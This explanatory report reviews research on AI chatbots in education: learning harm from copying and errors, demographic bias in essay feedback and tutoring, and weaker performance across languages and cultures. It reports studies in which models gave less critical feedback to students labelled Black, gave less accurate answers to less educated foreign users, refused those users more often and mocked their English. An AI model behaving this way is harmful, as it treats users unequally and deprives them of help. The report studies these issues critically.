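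A third possibility is that learners in the mathematics trial had another source of correct information. Tutoring systems often check typed answers against a fixed key, separately from the written feedback. If this platform did so, a learner who followed a wrong hint would quickly find out that their answer was wrong. That would be much safer than an ordinary chatbot, where the same model explains the problem and judges the answer. No experiment here has varied whether learners get this separate check, or changed the test questions or the delay before the test while keeping the errors the same.

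### Wrong answers and copying in a Turkish high school

In the best-known trial of chatbots in school, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They mainly blame copying for the harm to learning, though the trial is often cited as evidence that AI errors harm learning. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

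In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chat window, or GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions to give hints and not full answers. Teachers had also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions and common student mistakes.

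Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base classes scored 17% lower than the textbook classes, while the GPT Tutor classes scored about the same as the textbook classes. Students who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less.

The researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right in 51% of attempts, used a partly or wholly wrong method in 42%, and made only an arithmetic mistake in 8%. Today's strongest models would do far better on such problems, but the high error rate makes the trial useful here because GPT Base made many errors on some problems and few on others, and each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

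During practice, the errors clearly affected students' scores. On a problem that GPT-4 always got right, access to GPT Base raised scores by about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a problem where its method was always wrong, students with access scored about 0.09 *lower* than those with only textbooks in the same analysis, so students did hand in wrong answers from GPT Base.

If students had also absorbed the wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues found no significant sign of this, and arithmetic errors were only weakly linked to exam scores. The researchers also reasoned that students who read the solutions would catch arithmetic slips more easily than faulty methods, yet both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. This suggests that students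 copied solutions without reading them closely enough to learn misconceptions from them.

However, the evidence for ruling out misconceptions as a cause is weaker than the evidence that copying did harm. The published estimates can be used to divide the average exam loss of 0.054 points into two rough parts. About 0.035 points would remain on problems that GPT-4 always got right, and about 0.02 would be associated with its errors. Neither figure is precise. For wrong methods, the 95% margin of error runs from no harm to an average loss of about 0.045 points, which would be most of the total. The problems that GPT-4 got wrong were also harder, which complicates the comparison.

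The GPT Tutor results also don't show whether errors lowered exam scores, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had the correct solutions, and it didn't give them to students. Testing a version that always gave the full correct answer would have separated these differences. If students who used it had still done worse on the exam, errors couldn't have been the reason.

### How a false explanation sticks

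Students who do read a faulty explanation risk becoming convinced that they understand the topic, which leaves them no reason to look for another explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) compared a correct video about force with one that presented common misconceptions as true, and found that viewers could finish the faulty video with this conviction.

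Misconceptions in a video can also help students learn, provided the video corrects them. In *Saying the Wrong Thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008) showed 364 first-year physics students one of four presentations on Newton's laws. Students learned more from the versions that raised and refuted common misconceptions than from the plain lectures. As with erroneous worked examples, the students found out which statements were wrong.

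AI can give a correct answer with a wrong explanation. *Don't be Fooled (2024)* examines the "misinformation effect" of such explanations, including what people know once they no longer have the AI's help. To find the error, students would have to follow the reasoning or try it on another question, because checking the answer against the back of the textbook would only confirm that it is correct.

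Students may still correct an error they strongly believe if someone points it out. In 2001 the psychologists Butterfield and Metcalfe found that when people got a quiz question wrong and then saw the right answer, they were more likely to correct the errors they had been most sure of, which the two called the *hypercorrection effect*. One explanation is that people are surprised when a confident answer turns out to be wrong, so they pay more attention.

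People can forget a correction and return to their original error. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) asked people science questions, gave them the right answers, and tested half of them immediately and the other half a week later. After a week, people were still more likely to correct errors they had been confident in than other errors. But when they had forgotten the correction, they were also more likely to repeat an old answer if they had been confident in it. Metcalfe and Miele (2014) found that an earlier practice test on the corrected answers helped prevent this. A student who discovers a chatbot error would therefore do well to read the correction and then answer the question again from memory.

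These experiments mostly used short factual questions, and the errors were the participants' own. They show how people respond once they learn that they were wrong. But a student who doesn't notice a chatbot's error may never learn of it, or may learn of it only when an exam is marked.

### What happens after weeks or months

There is very little long-term evidence about chatbot errors. The Turkish students took each exam in the same session as the practice, and the programming students answered the altered questions minutes after the originals. Steinbach and colleagues say that long-term effects still need study. According to a guide by the software company Respan (2026), as of May 2026 nobody had published a comparison of how often students learn false things from AI and from human teachers.

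Some studies follow learning with AI for longer but don't isolate the effect of its errors. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports an experiment on mathematics practice that included a delayed test. Results were most encouraging when students used AI within a system that required three correct answers in a row, but even those gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material from one exercise. Because the experiment tested tutoring as a whole, it can't show whether students retained any false statements.

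*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. This may mean that errors did no great damage, since the newer version is more accurate, but the analysis suggests that the tasks may have been easy enough for both versions. It also found no significant difference between short and long periods of use. That comparison doesn't show whether misconceptions last, because even a term-long course can end with a test the next day. Detecting lasting misconceptions would require recording the chatbot's errors and checking whether students repeated them after they had stopped using it.

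## Do students get different answers because of who they are?

Leila, the invented ninth-grader, couldn't tell from her list of jobs that boys who sent the same message got different suggestions. Researchers look for this kind of bias with a *paired audit*, a test that changes only one detail about the student and compares the answers. For example, they might ask a model for feedback on the same essay twice, once saying the writer is a girl and once saying the writer is a boy. Because a model's answers also vary by chance, they repeat the comparison over hundreds of essays and check whether the differences are consistently in the same direction.

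Suppose the girl reads that her essay has a warm, personal voice, and the boy reads that his second claim needs evidence. A teacher could defend either comment. But if this difference between girls and boys keeps recurring, the boys get more help with building an argument, and neither student could work this out from their own feedback.

### One line added to an essay

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) audited AI feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half of the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 3) played a middle-school English teacher and wrote comments to "best address the student's needs". The instructions differed only in one added line, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino"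 or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class", which the baseline version left out.

The team then looked for words that appeared significantly more often in one version than in another. Feedback for students labelled Black used *powerful*, *excellent* and *experience* more often than feedback for students labelled White, and used *evidence*, *claim*, *unclear* and *grammar* less often. One comment began "Your personal story is powerful!", and another suggested that community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". A comment for a student labelled White advised against writing in the first person and recommended "presenting factual evidence".

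The feedback also reflected stereotypes about other groups. GPT-4o's feedback for a student labelled Asian included advice to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". GPT-3.5's feedback for a student labelled female included a comment that service could "benefit girls like us". Students labelled as English learners got more comments on spelling, tenses and apostrophes, and fewer on evidence, reasoning and counterarguments. Students labelled as having a learning disability got more praise and more advice to write shorter, simpler sentences.

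Tan and colleagues connect these shifts with earlier research on human teachers, which found that some overpraise minority students' work and some hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Models trained on human writing could learn both habits.

The paper's word lists don't support its further claim well that feedback for Black students assumed weak English. *Spelling*, *grammar* and *correct* all appeared less often in feedback for students labelled Black than for those labelled White, which looks more like withheld criticism.

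To measure the size of the shifts, the team calculated what share of the feedback each label's 20 most distinctive words made up. The calculation left out very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Line added about the student | Share of these words with no line added | Increase with the line added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 |
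| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Does not meet academic standards | 10.6% | 2.4 |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 |

The words typical of the "Black" label nearly tripled, while the line about being female changed little. Some increase was almost certain because the team chose the words for being common in that same feedback, so the sizes of the increases are more informative than the fact that they are all positive. The study counted words and did not ask teachers to rate the comments, so it can't show how much useful criticism any student lost.

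Students rarely tell a chatbot their race, but many give their name. When the chatbot had only a name to go on, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the shifts were smaller, less consistent and often hard to distinguish from noise. Feedback for students with Black-associated names still used more of the words typical of feedback for students labelled "Black". When a name was not typically White or not typically male, the feedback used slightly more of the words typical of feedback for unmotivated students or students with a learning disability.

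### John, Emily and the Seagoing Cowgirls

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, looked only at gender, using a different set of 600 student essays and six models, some newer. In one test, they told the model that the essay came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. In the other, they said nothing about the writer but swapped gendered words in the essay, such as changing "he" to "she" or the reverse.

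Du and colleagues measured how much the feedback differed by the distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, which compares a difference with the ordinary spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Telling the model about John or Emily had a large effect on Llama-3-8B (about 1.2), a medium one on GPT-4o mini (0.6) and a small one on GPT-5 mini (0.2). The team found no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. Gender may not fully explain these effects, because the name and the type of school changed along with it.

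Swapping male words for female ones shifted the feedback from all six models by a small to medium amount, while the reverse swap hardly changed it. Some swaps changed more than gender, as when an essay about the Seagoing Cowboys became one about "Seagoing Cowgirls". Feedback often repeats an essay's words, so its wording could shift without any change in the teaching. But that should happen with both swaps, so it doesn't explain why the feedback shifted mainly in one direction.

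Du and colleagues conclude that feedback for boys encouraged independence ("You could...") and feedback for girls gave more orders ("Avoid..."). Their counts for GPT-4o mini suggest a much smaller gap than these examples do. The score for supportive phrasing was 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unspecified. Emily's score was closer to John's than to Alex's.

### Labels and the difficulty of an explanation

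A label can also affect the difficulty of the explanation a student gets. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models with labels for race, gender, religion, disability, income and national origin. In one task, the model chose from ready-made explanations of a topic at three or five levels of difficulty, and in the other it wrote its own.

GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with a story about trading apples for oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It told a Christian student that plumbing was a way to look after God's gifts. The models often answered a Hispanic student in Spanish, although the request was in English.

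The bias did not always follow the usual stereotype. GPT-4o gave disabled students harder texts than non-disabled students when it chose an explanation, but simpler ones when it wrote its own. A text that is too hard can hold a student back as much as one that is too easy, so either difference could be a problem.

Weissburg and colleagues found the most bias for income and disability and the least for gender and race, but their scoring removes the size of the differences. They take each label's average level, subtract the average for its group of labels, and divide by the spread within that group. If low-, middle- and high-income students got average levels of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, the scores would be the same as for 2.49, 2.50 and 2.51. The study shows that labels changed the explanations, but its ranking is weak evidence of which label changed them most.

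### Whole tutoring conversations

An AI tutor makes more decisions than a feedback tool. It has to notice a mistake, decide how much of the answer to reveal, and give the student something to do next. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those decisions change with a student's background, using 907 mathematics questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry.

Five models acted as the tutor. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, also played the student in every conversation, with instructions to be struggling and unmotivated and often to ask for the answer. In the main test, only the tutor received the background detail, as in "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class". There were nine such descriptions:

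- female or male
- native-born or immigrant
- first language English or another language
- low-income, middle-class or high-income family

Each conversation ran for up to ten turns. A language model then scored every tutor message on five points: whether it addressed the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student with a specific task and softened its corrections. Four other measures came from counts, such as the number of turns and the share of the tutor's messages that contained a question.

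To compare two groups, Zhao and colleagues take the difference between their scores on each question. They rank the differences by size, ignoring plus and minus signs. *W*+ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences, and *W*− is the sum for the negative ones. The effect size, called the *rank-biserial correlation*, is:

r = (*W*+ − *W*−) / (*W*+ + *W*−)

Suppose five questions give differences of +0.2, +0.1, −0.05, +0.3 and −0.15. We rank them from smallest to largest, ignoring signs, so 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 get ranks 1 to 5. The ranks of the positive differences are 2, 4 and 5, which add up to 11, and those of the negative differences are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. So r = (11 − 4) / (11 + 4) = 7/15, or about 0.47.

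An r of zero means the differences balance out, and an r of 1 or −1 means they all favour the same group. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10, where the ranks split roughly 55 to 45, as the smallest effect that matters in practice. The measure shows how consistently the differences favour one group, but not how large they are. If all five differences in the example were ten times smaller, r would still be 7/15.

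The table below averages the paper's results for the five scored points across the three subjects. It ignores the sign of r, so it shows how much the tutoring varied but not who got the better version.

| Tutor | Gender | Family income | First language | Immigration | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
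| TutorRL-7B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

More capable tutors were not fairer. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team considers the weakest of the five, varied its answers least between students. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a much larger model that works through intermediate steps, treated boys and girls almost alike but had the widest gaps for first language and immigration.

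Averaged over all five tutors, first language is highest at 0.12, immigration and income are both about 0.10, and gender is 0.08. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration matter more than gender and income, but the larger role for immigration comes mostly from DeepSeek.

The tutors also differed in which students they favoured. For addressing mistakes in physics, r for first language was −0.63 with DeepSeek and +0.40 with TutorRL. The opposite signs mean that students with the same background could gain from one tutor and lose from the other.

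TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in how to teach. In physics and chemistry, this training reduced the bias in how gently the tutor corrected mistakes. But it increased the bias linked to first language in all three subjects.

Some of this variation is chance. Even a perfectly fair tutor would score above zero in the table, because random differences push each r slightly above or below zero and the averages ignore the sign. If the direction of every difference were random, the average would be about 0.04 with 500 questions and about 0.075 with 150, and higher if many pairs tied. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 questions in each science, to save money, so its figures are noisier than the others. DeepSeek and Llama answered the full set, so the gap between them is more convincing.

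The paper's confidence intervals, which should show how much could be due to chance, extend 0.1 plus 0.4 times the size of r on each side, up to a limit of 0.28, whether the tutor answered 150 questions or 907. This is odd because, according to the paper, the intervals come from resampling the data, which should give wider intervals for fewer questions. Until the team explains the pattern, the intervals are a poor guide to which individual effects are real.

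In a second test, the tutor received only a name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. The name alone produced gaps, mainly in physics, where the average gap was about 0.14. Llama-3.1-8B varied more with names in physics than it had with stated backgrounds, which doesn't fit the weaker effects that Tan and colleagues found. With only four names, though, a difference might come from a particular name rather than the group it represents.

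In a third test, Zhao and colleagues gave the tutor and the simulated student either matching or conflicting information about the student's gender. The gaps were larger when the information conflicted in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. The researchers take this as evidence that what the tutor is told about the student causes much of the difference.

### Weaker English and less schooling

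The differences described so far are in tone, emphasis and teaching method. An earlier study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether some users also get less accurate answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and counted the correct answers. One biography was of a neuroscientist from Boston, and another was of Alexei, from a small Russian village, who wrote that book learning was "not my strong".

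In the best-controlled comparison, the biographies had similar wording and the same hobbies, and differed only in education and country. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science exam questions that each model got right.

| User described | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
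| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's performance barely changed. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the same questions with the less educated Iranian's biography. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so much of its drop probably came from the extra text before the question.

Across the study, Claude declined to answer less educated foreign users 11% of the time, compared with under 4% when it was given no user biography. For example, it named nuclear bombs as the answer to a physics question without a biography, but declined to discuss explosives with a less educated Russian. It also mocked or patronised some users by imitating broken English.

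Some of these replies suggest that the model was role-playing the person in the biography instead of responding to them. When asked about inflation, it answered, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Role-playing still leaves the user without an answer, but it is a different fault from treating the user as unable to understand one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't usually introduce themselves this way, and that the biographies they used, many of them written by a language model, were caricatures that may exaggerate the results.

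The study was formally published in March 2026 with the same title and the same conclusions about "state-of-the-art" models. Those models were about two years old by then, so the later date doesn't make the study evidence about current chatbots.

A newer experiment tested the effect of weak English without saying anything about the user. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) took real requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate them into English of varying quality. They rated each translation from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 34 publicly downloadable models 5,000 of the translated requests, which were for writing tasks such as summaries, letters and edits.

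The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but poorly organised requests with limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. Each one-point improvement in a request's rating was associated with a reply rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, using a model ten times larger was associated with a rise of about 0.21 points.

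These effects are small for a single step, but a learner of English may be several steps behind on several ratings at once. The effects can also occur without the model inferring anything about the student. A low content rating means the request is vague or lacks detail, and a vague request tends to get a worse reply whoever writes it. The disadvantage still falls mainly on people who find English hard, some of whom use a chatbot for that reason. These students may do better writing the request in their first language, though how well that works depends on the language.

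### When adapting to a student is good teaching

Good teachers adapt to their students. They explain things more simply to a beginner than to an expert, and they may encourage a discouraged student before criticising the work. A difference between two answers in a paired audit is therefore not always a fault. Tan and colleagues say that adapting to students may be better than ignoring who they are, provided the tool's makers disclose how it adapts.

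Unlike "Black", the label "English language learner" indicates at least roughly what a student needs. But even a relevant label is a poor substitute for the student's work. If an English learner hands in an essay with one misspelt word and no counterargument, a teacher who reads it would mostly discuss the missing counterargument. In the audit by Tan and colleagues, the English learner label shifted comments towards spelling and tenses even though the essays were the same, so the model was relying partly on an expectation about the writer.

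What the student loses also matters. Encouraging an unmotivated student does no harm if the student still gets the criticism. Explaining a comment in short sentences may help a student with a learning disability read it, but telling that student to write shorter sentences sets a lower goal for their writing. An AI should explain something in Spanish if a student asks it to, but not just because the student is described as Hispanic, since that student may not speak Spanish.

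None of these studies gave the different answers to real students and measured what they learned. The concern about harm comes mainly from research on human teachers, whose low expectations can hold students back. A chatbot's praise might matter less than a teacher's, because the student doesn't have to face the chatbot in class the next day. But it might matter more if the same chatbot gives a student feedback on every essay for years.

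### How much of this happens in ordinary use?

Most of these experiments make bias easier to find than it would be in everyday use. A student who pastes in an essay seldom adds a line about race or income. The prompts also encouraged the models to use the label. Weissburg and colleagues asked for an explanation that suited the student's "experience and prior knowledge", but the label was the only information about either, so a model could follow the request only by guessing from it.

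EduFair-Bench is also limited by its use of a simulated student. The student was always struggling and unmotivated, and a small model wrote its lines. Real students make different mistakes, give up at different points and may object to a patronising reply. Zhao and colleagues say researchers should check the results with real learners before drawing strong conclusions about classrooms. They used a simulation partly because deliberately exposing children to biased tutoring would be unethical.

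Still, a model can get information about a student without the student typing a label. School platforms hold records of grades, disabilities and language support, and a tutoring tool connected to them may pass these to the model. Some chatbots store details from earlier conversations. Leila mentioned her gender and grade in passing, as many teenagers might. Models can also infer a good deal from how a student writes, although Tan and colleagues found that the essay writers' real characteristics had far smaller effects than the added labels, often about a tenth of the size.

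Paired audits can also miss bias. They hold the student's words constant, so they can't detect a disadvantage that comes from how different students write, which Zhou and colleagues measured. Most also change one characteristic at a time. In the MIT study, the less educated Iranian fared much worse with Claude 3 Opus than either the educated Iranian or the less educated American, so testing each characteristic separately would have missed most of the problem.

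The newest proprietary models in these audits are GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. None of the audits tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which led other tests in late 2026, and the existing results are too mixed to support a safe guess about them. GPT-5 mini reacted less to a stated gender than GPT-4o mini did in the essay study, but the more capable tutors in EduFair-Bench showed no such improvement. The audits also mostly sent requests directly to the models, without the added instructions, stored memories and student records that a finished product may use. A school could check its own tutor with a small paired audit, submitting the same few dozen essays under different student profiles and resubmitting some with the same profile to see how much the feedback varies even when nothing has changed.

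## How well do answers serve students outside the English-speaking West?

Paired audits check whether answers change with a student's gender, background or name, but an answer that every student gets can still serve some of them badly. Sita, an invented fourteen-year-old in Nepal, asks a chatbot in Nepali about compound interest, the plants of the lowland Terai region and a border dispute with India. The interest calculation may contain a mistake that the model wouldn't have made in English, and the example may be in dollars. The model may lack information about the Terai and list plants that don't grow there. Its account of the dispute may give only one country's side.

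A chatbot can have any of these faults without the others. For example, it may describe the plants of the Terai accurately but still explain interest with examples in dollars.

### The same mathematics exercise in three languages

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *Investigating Bias*, had three language models explain how to solve each of 628 short mathematics exercises in English, German and Arabic. The exercises followed the German curriculum for grades 2 to 10. A panel of three language models then ranked the three language versions of each explanation for clarity, accuracy and teaching value. No model judged its own work.

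| Model | English ranked best | German ranked best | Arabic ranked best | No agreed winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen-plus | 40% | 31% | 28% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 29% | 33% | 1% |

If language made no difference, explanations in each language would win about a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results were close to that even split, and its Arabic explanations won more often than its German ones. GPT-4o-mini's results were far from even.

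These rankings don't measure how often the Arabic explanations were wrong. Even when all three versions were correct, the judges tended to prefer the one that explained more. Rankings also don't show the size of a gap, so a version that is only slightly worse each time still loses every comparison. The judges may also read Arabic less well than English. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that models may mistake concise Arabic for an incomplete explanation, but no people rated the explanations to check this.

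Multiple-choice exams measure correctness more directly. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares Claude models from 2025 on exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Claude Opus 4.1's score in Hindi was 96.8% of its English score, compared with 89.8% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score in Yoruba was 52.7% of its English score.

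Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score makes the gap look smaller than it is for a student. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in English and 80.3% of that score in Yoruba, it gets about 72 right in Yoruba. Its errors rise from 10 to 28, so a Yoruba speaker would see nearly three times as many.

Newer models still tend to do worse in other languages than in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents on multi-step tasks in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7% of tasks within three tries in English and 73.6% on average in the other languages. On a single try the gap was 14 points. The tasks were not homework, and faulty translations may account for some of the gap.

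Models don't always perform best in English, however. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three models on reading comprehension in 12 languages, and scores were higher in several Romance languages than in English. Asking a chatbot which languages it handles can't replace testing it, because the languages a model lists as supported can differ sharply from those in which it works reliably, according to *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026).

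### Little-known places and events

A model can also lack local knowledge in every language. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, reports how Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, described the 1941 massacres of Jews at Liubar in Ukraine. Bard reused details from Babyn Yar, a much better-known massacre in Kyiv, and so made false claims about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part.

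The UNESCO paper also draws on an audit that *High-Risk Memories* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) describes in more detail. In September 2023, the researchers asked Bard, Bing Chat and ChatGPT 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, putting each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They compared the 666 responses with accounts from Western and Ukrainian historians.

Even the best combination of chatbot and language gave fully accurate answers about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian were fully accurate about 30% of the time or less. In English, Bard and ChatGPT got about 70% of general questions about the Holocaust right, but the chatbots usually did worse on specific, lesser-known massacres. Bard also declined to answer more than 30% of the questions in Russian, compared with about 1% in English.

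These chatbots are now three years old, and the researchers asked each question only once, so the percentages are weak evidence of how Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra would perform. The weaker results on little-known events fit the argument about rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, cites a test with a similar pattern, in which models ranked American holidays accurately by popularity but did much worse with events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

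### Teaching Nepal's curriculum

School science and mathematics depend much less on local facts. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions from Nepal's approved textbooks for grades 5 to 10. People familiar with the curriculum marked each answer pass or fail on seven points, including the three below.

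| Model | Facts correct | Clear for the grade | Examples suit Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.6% | 90.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.0% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.1% | 77.5% | 80.1% |

The models had the subject knowledge, but some often used examples unsuited to Nepal, such as prices in US dollars or Western holidays. Kimi K2 did worst in Grade 5 mathematics, where only 61% of its examples were suitable. Its developer is Chinese, so a model built in one Asian country won't necessarily use examples that suit another.

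Unclear explanations were a bigger problem for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than foreign examples. The models' explanations were unclear about 9% of the time, for instance because they skipped steps or used university vocabulary with ten-year-olds.

The relevance scores are an imprecise measure of Western bias because an example also failed if it was merely generic. Some questions mentioned Nepal, such as one about photosynthesis in Terai plants and one about a loan in Nepalese rupees, so a student who leaves out such cues might get worse examples. The paper doesn't say how many questions it used, but its figure of 61.29% for Kimi K2 in Grade 5 mathematics matches 19 passes out of 31, so that score may rest on only 31 questions.

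No students took part in the study, so it can't show how much a foreign example slows them down. A fourteen-year-old can probably calculate interest in dollars, but a younger child may first have to work out what a dollar is. Acharya and colleagues recommend repeating the test in Nepali and extending it to the humanities and social studies, where local knowledge matters more.

### Writing about Diwali with autocomplete

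AI suggestions can also bring foreign defaults into a student's own writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indian and 58 American adults to write short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

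One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with AI, described lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth". An essay about biryani written without AI mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Much of the AI-assisted writing would fit almost any festival or spicy dish, though nothing in it is false.

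The AI suggestions made everyone's writing more alike, but they increased the similarity between Indian and American writing more than the similarity within either group. A program that guessed each writer's country from the text was right 91% of the time when people wrote without AI and 84% when they used it. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, not far above chance. With AI, Indians' writing also shifted more towards that of Americans writing alone than Americans' writing shifted towards that of Indians writing alone, although both shifts were small. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because the AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

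The effect on what people chose to write about is much less clear. GPT-4o's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, yet the share of Indian participants who wrote about Christmas was about the same with AI (5 of 36) as without it (3 of 24).

AI can also shift writing away from Western habits. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 175 Japanese and American employees write to a supervisor in their own language. Each wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect AI draft full of apologies. Both drafts shifted people's writing towards the draft's style. Japanese writers shifted most with the direct draft and Americans with the indirect one. Part of that difference is almost inevitable, because someone who already apologises a lot has less room to shift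 towards an apologetic draft.

The researchers also picked the drafts that contrasted most in style, so everyday drafts should have weaker effects. Three models wrote much more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English, so writing in one's own language may avoid some of the mismatch.

Neither experiment studied school essays. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) examined students' essays and found that AI access had little effect on length, readability or variety of vocabulary. When the students wrote without AI a week later, no traces of AI text remained. But the study didn't compare cultures, and an essay can lose cultural details such as Laxmi and the cows without becoming shorter or harder to read.

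### Romanian history in four languages

Students who ask about contested history can get different accounts depending on the language they use. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 disputed statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models answered yes or no, rated their agreement from 1 to 10, and wrote a short essay. An LLM judge then scored how strongly the essay supported the statement.

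Answers in the different languages almost fully agreed that the Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania, and that the Romanian lands had been part of the Ottoman Empire to varying degrees. They diverged on statements tied to national identity. The researchers scored how closely the answers in each language matched the overall consensus, where 1 is full agreement. Hungarian answers scored 0.38 on whether Transylvania, which both Romania and Hungary have claimed, was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Russian answers scored 0.31 on whether the population and culture of Roman Dacia continued after the Romans left, and 0.15 on whether the communist leader Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

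A low score doesn't show which answer is wrong, because the consensus is only the answer most of the models gave. The wording matters too, since people can accept the same census figures and still disagree about whether they justify "predominantly", and a translation may make "irrefutable" stronger or weaker.

Chance also explains some of the differences. Models gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four identical runs for only 75% to 81% of the statements, depending on the language. They also often reversed their position when asked for a rating instead. The instructions banned "It depends", even though a good history answer might begin that way, so a student who asks an open question may get a more balanced reply than these results suggest.

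### Where the tilt comes from

Much of the problem starts with the training text, which covers some languages, places and events heavily and others hardly at all. A model therefore has less text to learn from about Liubar than about Babyn Yar. When writers in different countries describe a dispute differently, the model may learn a different account in each language.

The software that splits text into *tokens*, the chunks a model processes, usually works best for English. It may keep a common English word whole but split an Amharic one into many fragments, which makes the word's meaning harder for the model to learn. This can lower accuracy in a language, but it doesn't explain why a model's examples give prices in dollars.

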